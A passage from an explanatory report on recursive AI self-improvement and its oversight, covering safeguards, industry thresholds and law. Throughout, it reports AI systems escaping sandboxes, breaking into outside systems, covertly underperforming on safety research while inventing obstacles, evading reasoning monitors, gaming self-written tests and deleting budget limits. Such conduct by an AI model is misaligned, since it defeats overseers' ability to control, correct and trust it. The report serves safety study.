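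An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked some action, such as giving a refund, with good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models then took actions that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business. Because the records were invented, this figure measures how easily such records mislead a model, not how often they would arise in practice.

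The effect of memory on an agent's safety depends on what the agent remembers. Pu and colleagues describe a web agent that took more unsafe actions when it remembered tasks it had carried out. When it remembered refusals, it took fewer unsafe actions but also refused more legitimate requests.

*SEABench* (2026) compares self-updating agents with fixed ones on the same sequences of tasks. It finds that an update that helps with one task can cause safety violations in a later one. Tools and skills are especially vulnerable because the agent reuses their code, including any mistakes. The benchmark is designed to find failures, so its results don't show how common they are in normal use. There is also some direct evidence from recursive systems. Pu and colleagues report that insecure habits learned from corrupted feedback passed to later versions.

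A reviewer who read every change would probably reject a skill that openly bypasses a permission check. They would be less likely to reject a list of sensible coding tips, even if those tips made the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. To catch that, they would need to run a safety test after each update. Small declines are harder to catch because each version may look almost as safe as the one before, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original.

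Even imperfect review can greatly reduce the risk of lasting faults. If each change has a 1% chance of adding a lasting fault, 100 changes without review have a 63% chance of adding at least one. If reviewers catch four out of five faults, that chance falls to 18%. These figures assume that faults are independent, but in practice one fault can make the next more likely.

### Tests that change along with the system

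Suppose a bin-packing system can choose the lists on which it tests its rules. It drops the lists where its current rule wastes the most bins, and the average score improves even though the rule hasn't changed. It then scores the next rule only on the easier lists that remain, so it can select a rule that does badly on the ones it dropped. After several rounds, the latest score can't be meaningfully compared with the first, because they were measured on different lists.

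Pu and colleagues describe a similar failure in a system that revised its skills and its evaluator together. When researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, a metric for generated reports passed almost all of them. In another experiment, systems kept doing well on tests they had written themselves while their results on sealed tests got worse. Using an external test to decide which changes to accept reduced the damage. Both findings about changing tests are direct, but the claim that the damage would keep growing over many generations is an inference.

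A human reviewer can usually spot an edit to the tests easily, and then reject it or score the old and new versions on both sets of tests. The reviewer can't do this if they see only a summary with a higher score.

The original tests may also be too weak to rely on. Pu and colleagues cite TeSearch, a method for finding better tests. On one coding agent, the project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, so someone who approved everything that passed them would have let through about three-quarters of those revisions. TeSearch's tests rejected 59.9%, but they also rejected 4.0% of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged.

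### Changes that arrive faster than people can review them

As a system becomes faster and cheaper to run, it can propose more changes, while the number of people able to judge them grows slowly. When changes start to queue for review, the organization can wait for reviewers, check a random sample, or have another model review and summarize the changes. Waiting gives up some of the speed, a sample of one change in ten has only a 10% chance of including a particular bad one, and a summary may omit an important fault.

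How soon this becomes a problem depends on how much people have to read. AIDE² accepted only seven rewrites in eight days, so one person could probably have reviewed them all. The agents that tried to train bad behaviours out of small models produced 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a *capability–control gap*, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. Neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and the safety margin may remain adequate even as the gap grows. The claim that a review backlog will make self-improvement dangerous is therefore an inference, though incidents in ordinary AI development give it some support.

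In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its offline restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. A fast self-improving system could complete several rounds of changes in that time, though this model was not rewriting itself. OpenAI expects staff to pause a flagged activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. Under such a rule, people review only the activity that the monitor flags.

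Human approval before release can still stop a bad version. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month after tests showed that it sometimes exceeded its authority and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. But a decision about release comes too late to prevent incidents during internal evaluations, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the recent incidents with rogue agents had largely happened there.

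A slower process also gives faults time to appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A system that adopted each version as soon as it passed the existing tests would have skipped this trial period.

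OpenAI also concluded that it has to judge both whether each action is allowed and where the whole sequence of actions is leading. The same reasoning applies to changes to an agent. One update might let the agent read customer files, and another might let it send messages outside the company. Each could be useful, but together they would allow a leak. A person who approved them weeks apart could easily miss that risk, as could an automatic rule that tests each update separately.

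### Losing track of how the system works

Under an acceptance rule, a system can adopt a change that nobody has explained, and later changes then build on it. If people later have to decide whether to stop or correct the system, they may have little information except its own description of what it does. This loss of understanding can begin early. AIDE² reports that its final agent's gains were hard to explain.

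The evidence that the problem grows with capability comes from individual models. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier models to disguise its written reasoning, though it could not do so consistently on complicated problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. In a later evaluation, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

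Pu and colleagues cite a more direct test, RSI Control Arena, in which an AI system tries to sabotage the training of its successor without doing worse on its assigned task. Some attacks succeeded. Monitors caught more attacks when they could read the system's reasoning, but still missed some. The test shows that such sabotage is possible but doesn't measure how likely a model is to attempt it.

Requiring approval slows the loss of understanding, because someone has to explain each change to a person who can reject it. It offers little protection if the reviewer cannot follow the explanation and approves the change anyway.

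### Worse work on safety research

Delegating research to AI systems also creates the risk that a model will do some kinds of research worse than others without telling anyone. OpenAI reported a case of this in November 2026, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable.

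Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports Astra's gap after the researchers removed successive groups of attempts.

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
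| Also excluding any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt was therefore correlated with poor work, even when the model never stated a decision to hold back. This does not prove that the doubt caused the poor work, because attempts without doubt may have differed in other ways.

Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user. In an experiment that trained a model to evade monitors, Astra decided not to fix a piece of code and did not tell the researchers. In employees' everyday use, such decisions appeared in its reasoning for 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates may understate how often Astra withheld help, since most of the gap in the coding experiment came from attempts where its reasoning stated no such decision.

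The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that one of the graders used in training scored silent withholding relatively higher than open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model left out of its reasoning.

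Researchers quoted by thezvi disagree about how alarming the result is. Some think the model was uncomfortable with tasks that resemble misuse, such as training another model to break its rules. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply say it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks such a surprise is a reason to back off from recursive self-improvement.

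OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions. Employees noticed the problem because Astra kept abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. One project had made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researchers switched to another model. In an autonomous research process, the system might record that the safety method did not work and move on. A person who approved only the final results might accept that conclusion unless they had another model repeat the work. If the same system did capabilities research at full strength, safety research could fall behind even if both received equal computing power.

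### Research by people and AI together

Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people should stay involved in research because working jointly with AI would be both faster and safer. They propose training AI systems to work with people at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect joint research to be faster because people and AI currently have different strengths, and major advances have often come after many dead ends and required both new data and new methods. They also expect it to be safer because people can redirect the work at each step, while an autonomous system might pursue a goal that leaves out human needs.

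Weston and Foerster make their claim about speed in a position paper, and experiments give it mixed support. Human direction helped the agents in one of the Anthropic studies described earlier, but starting from human ideas made little difference in the other. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As that happens, waiting for human input would delay research more and improve it less, so a competitor that left people out might move ahead.

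Weston and Foerster could reply that developers have put much more effort into training models to code than into training them to collaborate on research, so current comparisons may underestimate what people and models could do together. They also aim for better research rather than more papers. Their approach would still end with a superintelligent system able to improve itself, but people would have had more opportunities to shape it along the way.

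### Whether approval and safety research can keep up

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that human approval will remain meaningful. He compares the person approving a change to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple program, people will find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its even more capable successor is safe.

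One reply to Conitzer's doubt is that a reviewer can be less capable than the system proposing a change if the reviewer requires a machine-checked proof. But a proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe would need a formal definition of safety for such systems, and nobody has one. The doubt therefore remains strongest for the most important changes.

Conitzer also doubts that people can fully automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act according to human goals and values. If AI takes over all of this work, creating the automated researcher is the last alignment work people do. They would have to get it right without understanding the situations the researcher will face. He thinks automated alignment research is better than nothing if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but he would not rely on it.

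Others expect safety work to keep pace because people can hand it over gradually and learn from mistakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying that safeguards can develop step by step with models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso adds that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Both are talking about safety work in general. For automated research, the best support comes from the experiments in which agents found better ways than people did to correct measurable failures.

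The reply is that these conditions might not last, because people would have fewer chances to notice and correct a failure if AI systems greatly shortened the time between model generations. Conitzer points out that leading models have recently shown several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some support to both sides. The model was a less reliable safety researcher than its monitors indicated, but people discovered this while they could still change how they trained its successors.

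Conitzer acknowledges that self-improvement may also stall and produce only somewhat better AI. Some of the growth estimates in the previous section are consistent with this. If each improvement takes longer than the last, people have more time to test and repair each version. But the coding agent in the misevolution study lost much of its tendency to refuse after only three rounds, so a process can do harm before it slows down. Developers also cannot be sure in advance which processes will stall.

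People who expect recursive self-improvement to take off disagree about what would follow. At an event in October 2026 run by the safety organization FAR.AI, Conitzer's working group tried to list conditions for going ahead with it. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, still working mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can understand, or AI whose thinking people cannot understand at all. In that last case, people could not give useful feedback on its decisions, even if the system requested it.

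### When two developers face the same choice

A developer that values human approval may still drop it because it expects a rival to do so. Conitzer models this kind of pressure as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. Each process does expected damage r to both players, whoever started it. If the damage from two processes adds up, each player's payoff is:

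| | Other player starts | Other player does not start |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **Player does not start** | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If r is below 1, both players therefore start. Each then receives 1 − 2r, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither started whenever r is above 1/2. The game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both like less, only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer works through three values:

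| r | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start, and both lose (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |

Two such processes might be no more dangerous than one, if either all of them end in disaster or none do, and nobody knows which. Each player then receives 1 − r if both start. With r = 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by holding back, so it starts. If the rival holds back, the player gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by holding back, so it also holds back. Both outcomes are stable, although both players prefer the one where neither starts. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*.

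Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy candles too, but both would be better off without any.

The real situation is probably between these two cases. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2.

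Conitzer assumes that a rival's process affects a player only through the damage r. Changing this assumption does not affect a player's best reply to either of its rival's choices, but it can change the type of game. Suppose a player also loses 1/2 when its rival starts, perhaps because it loses customers. With r = 3/4 and damage that does not add up, each player gets −1/4 instead of 1/4 if both start. Starting is still the best choice for each, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

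What an agreement needs depends on the type of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties as well as a way to detect violations. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break the promise as long as it trusts the other to keep it, so reliable evidence that the other has held back may be enough. Either agreement must also define clearly what counts as starting, because companies may hand over decisions gradually. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could turn that gradual process into a definite choice.

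The players may also disagree about r, which nobody knows how to measure. If damage adds up, a developer that estimates r to be 1/4 will start even when its rival estimates it to be 3/2 and holds back.

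## Safeguards during a run and rules for the organisations that run it

A developer that lets a system improve itself can still limit what each change does. Suppose a company has a system that rewrites its own code to design better bin-packing rules for the company's data centres. The company can isolate the system from the outside world, fix its budget, protect the evaluator and require a person's approval for some changes. It can also keep a record of versions, restore an earlier one, or stop the run.

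### Isolation and budgets

Isolation keeps a faulty version from affecting anything outside the run. The packing system would work on copies of past workloads, with no connection to live machines or the internet.

Even a harmless task can lead a system to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in. OpenAI had a model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then uploading the result.

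Isolation makes work harder when it depends on outside information or when staff need remote access to the machines. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that disconnecting data centres completely would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted the extra security would justify this.

A partly isolated training environment can still have security weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then cut most of the connections to its training environments but kept a few for measurements, logs and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI told agents to attack these environments, and they found weaknesses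 in almost every remaining service.

A fixed budget limits how many changes can build up before a person reviews them. It also stops a version from winning just by using more resources, which is why AIDE² gave every candidate the same budget. The limit has to be outside the code the system can edit, since later versions of STOP deleted the limits written into their prompt. A budget that is too small can end a useful search early or favour changes that work only in short runs.

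There is little evidence that budgets prevent cheating. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, only an impractically tight cap on submissions stopped the agents from exploiting the scoring system. A developer can instead increase the budget in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it tested its models and safeguards in smaller runs. Increasing the budget in stages helps only with faults that already appear at the smaller scale.

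### Protecting the evaluator

A system that cannot edit its evaluator cannot raise its score by making the test easier. The drawback is that people have to find and repair the evaluator's faults, using the methods described earlier. The evidence for this safeguard is fairly good, since using an external test to decide which changes to accept reduced the damage in systems that had revised their own tests.

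But a system can learn unsafe behavior even from an evaluator it cannot edit. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system whose improvement procedure is editable. The benchmark contained tasks with self-signed certificates, which identify a website without confirmation from a recognized authority. In response, the meta agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

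People therefore have to protect the tasks as well as the scoring code. Gong and colleagues recommend including security checks when selecting changes, to reject versions that solve the task by breaking a rule. A scan for disabled certificate checks would probably have caught this fault, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

### Which changes need a person's decision

Having a person approve every change is slow, so a developer has to choose which kinds need approval. Pu and colleagues argue that people must reassess a system's protections if the system can alter how it validates changes, controls access, keeps data, records its actions or returns to earlier versions. These changes deserve priority because a faulty check can let many other errors through, whereas later checks may still catch an error in an ordinary component.

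For the packing system, the division might look like this:

| Proposed change | Does a person decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new formula for a bin's priority | No | The capacity check and held-out lists can catch a bad formula |
| A better tool for editing files | No | Tests can show whether it works, and it gives no new access |
| Different test lists or a new capacity check | Yes | Later scores would no longer mean the same thing |
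| Access to live machines or customer data | Yes | A mistake could do harm outside the run |
| A new procedure for proposing rewrites | Yes | It affects every later change |
| Shorter logs or fewer saved versions | Yes | People might be unable to trace or undo a fault |

Under this division, a person would have reviewed the AIDE² patch that stopped a scoring script from crashing, but not the rewrite that shortened its prompts. The system should not classify its own changes. File permissions can do this more reliably, because a system that cannot write to the evaluator or the access settings has to request any change to them.

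These rules delay each request, and some harmful changes will still look ordinary. For example, the saved coding strategies that made an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests would not have needed approval, so a developer would still need safety tests after each update. No study has yet compared different approval rules in a recursively self-improving system, so the case for this particular division rests mainly on reasoning.

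### Keeping and restoring versions

A useful record shows each version's parent, what changed, how the new version scored and why the system accepted it. People could then find every descendant of the version that first skipped certificate checks. Gong and colleagues point out that finding the same fault in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it, because similar tasks may have led each descendant to develop the fault separately. Investigators need both the record and separate tests of the descendants.

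A harness is mostly text, so storing its versions takes little space. Model weights take more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes per version, and the logs of a long run add to that.

Saved versions let people return to one from before a fault appeared. In the certificate experiment, this would have removed the bad instruction, which remained after further rounds on a clean benchmark. But the system also loses any useful changes made since then, unless people can add them back safely. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found little evidence on systems that people had repaired and then allowed to continue adapting.

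Restoring an earlier version also has limits. Restoring only the harness will not remove a habit the model has already learned in training, and no restoration undoes effects outside the system. Luo, Bai and colleagues note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of the NanoGPT agent would not have removed its upload from GitHub.

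### Stopping a run

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room that can cut off any research job from its models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence about its risks.
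2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the software that runs the model. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and refuses later requests.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. It isn't immediate because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the number of requests. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 more tokens in that time.

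The stop works even if the job's code ignores it, but it blocks only new output from the model. The rest of the job may continue to run, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent had already started could therefore keep running unless someone stopped it separately.

If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, which interrupts research across the company but cannot leave jobs running with no way to stop them. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms.

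A person or a monitoring system also has to notice the problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as producing the output it monitors. To test its newer monitors, the company replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but the monitors' designers already knew about the incident, and a different escape might be harder to detect.

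### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The September incident described in the previous section tested several of these safeguards at once. On September 20, a research model in training found a fault in the sandbox's DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France.

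A person acknowledged the monitors' alert within three minutes. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said this led to confusion about whether someone should have stopped it. The run continued for hours, although OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule in August.

If staff follow that rule and use Control Room, a similar run should now end within about 45 minutes: 15 for the alert, up to 30 for people to decide, and 35 seconds to stop the run. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but faster decisions would save much more time.

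OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and abandoned the training of the model involved. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. When training resumed, OpenAI replaced its frontier models' live internet access with a large stored collection of web pages, so they can practise finding information without affecting real websites. It also uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment for weaknesses.

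OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's rules for the whole life of a model. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The first review matters most for self-improvement, because employees can then use the model to work on the company's own code and experiments.

Isolation is also much weaker once staff start using a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can then give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring.

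Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

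### Company thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties safeguards to levels of model capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

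The table summarizes the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy and level | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Security controls at the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
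| Anthropic, lower level | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Stronger security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| Anthropic, upper level | The model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Still stronger security and a similar written case |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Protection of the model's weights, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
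| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety case as above |

These policies keep changing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved some of the strictest safeguards into the recommendations. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework.

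A trigger based on actual acceleration can come late. If AI progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for three months, the company will have made 15 months' worth of progress before it can confirm that the speed-up has lasted. It is also hard to know how much of the speed-up AI systems caused, as the previous sections explained. OpenAI's alternative trigger, a superhuman research agent, could in principle apply earlier, but it requires a trusted test of research ability.

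Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop development. OpenAI has released a model above its High threshold for self-improvement. No model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement, but OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had begun treating this as possible on August 7, when it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under stricter security, while many other jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard.

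On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common rules, which would let a careful company slow down without falling behind its rivals.

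The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

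Perplexity would also miss the improvements that AIDE² and Hyperagents made, because neither changed the model's weights. OpenAI proposes other tests alongside perplexity, but these would have to cover the whole agent to detect such improvements. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### What current law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies legal rules from California and the European Union. Neither set of rules requires a regulator to approve each self-improvement run.

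California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers and covers their internal use of models, mainly through planning and reporting requirements. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report serious safety incidents.

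The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and it generally exempts research and development before that point. Developers do have some earlier duties, such as notifying the European Commission about a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life.

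ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If the suit succeeds, it could make companies answerable for failures during internal research even where no law requires prior approval.

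### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

OpenAI says its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord. The assessors' work covers internal research. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would reveal it.

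One objection is that the assessors have too little access and freedom. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

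### Proposals for bans and common standards

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use.

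Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the process directly, but lawmakers would have to define the process. Under the broad definition in the first section, the ban could cover a small coding agent that rewrites its own harness. If it applied only to systems with no human decision between rounds, a company could add a quick approval to each round and continue much as before.

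Enforcement would be difficult too. Training a leading model takes a large computing cluster that inspectors could look for, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent completed 15 rounds for about $7,000. A ban on only large-scale runs would be easier to enforce but would not cover cheap ones. An American ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, so there would still be the problem of two rivals who each expect the other to start.

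OpenAI favours common standards over a ban. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. It also sees benefits in automated research, including cheaper AI, faster alignment research and better protection of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

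OpenAI's proposed standards would include shared measures of progress towards self-improvement, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and common procedures for reporting incidents. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law. OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system or a requirement for approval before release, so on their own they would not give a government the power to stop a run.

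The table compares what each set of rules would mean for a company whose system improves itself internally and never reaches customers.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an internal run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases and Control Room | Company practice | A job with agents needs an approved safety case, and staff can cut off its model |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Company policy, under revision | Safeguards apply during development |
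| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside assessors examine internal controls |
| California's law | In force for the largest developers | The company must plan for and report on risks from internal use |
| EU AI Act | In force | Most duties begin when a model goes on the market |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | It would restrict development itself |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Proposed, with the definition still open | It would prohibit runs that meet the definition |
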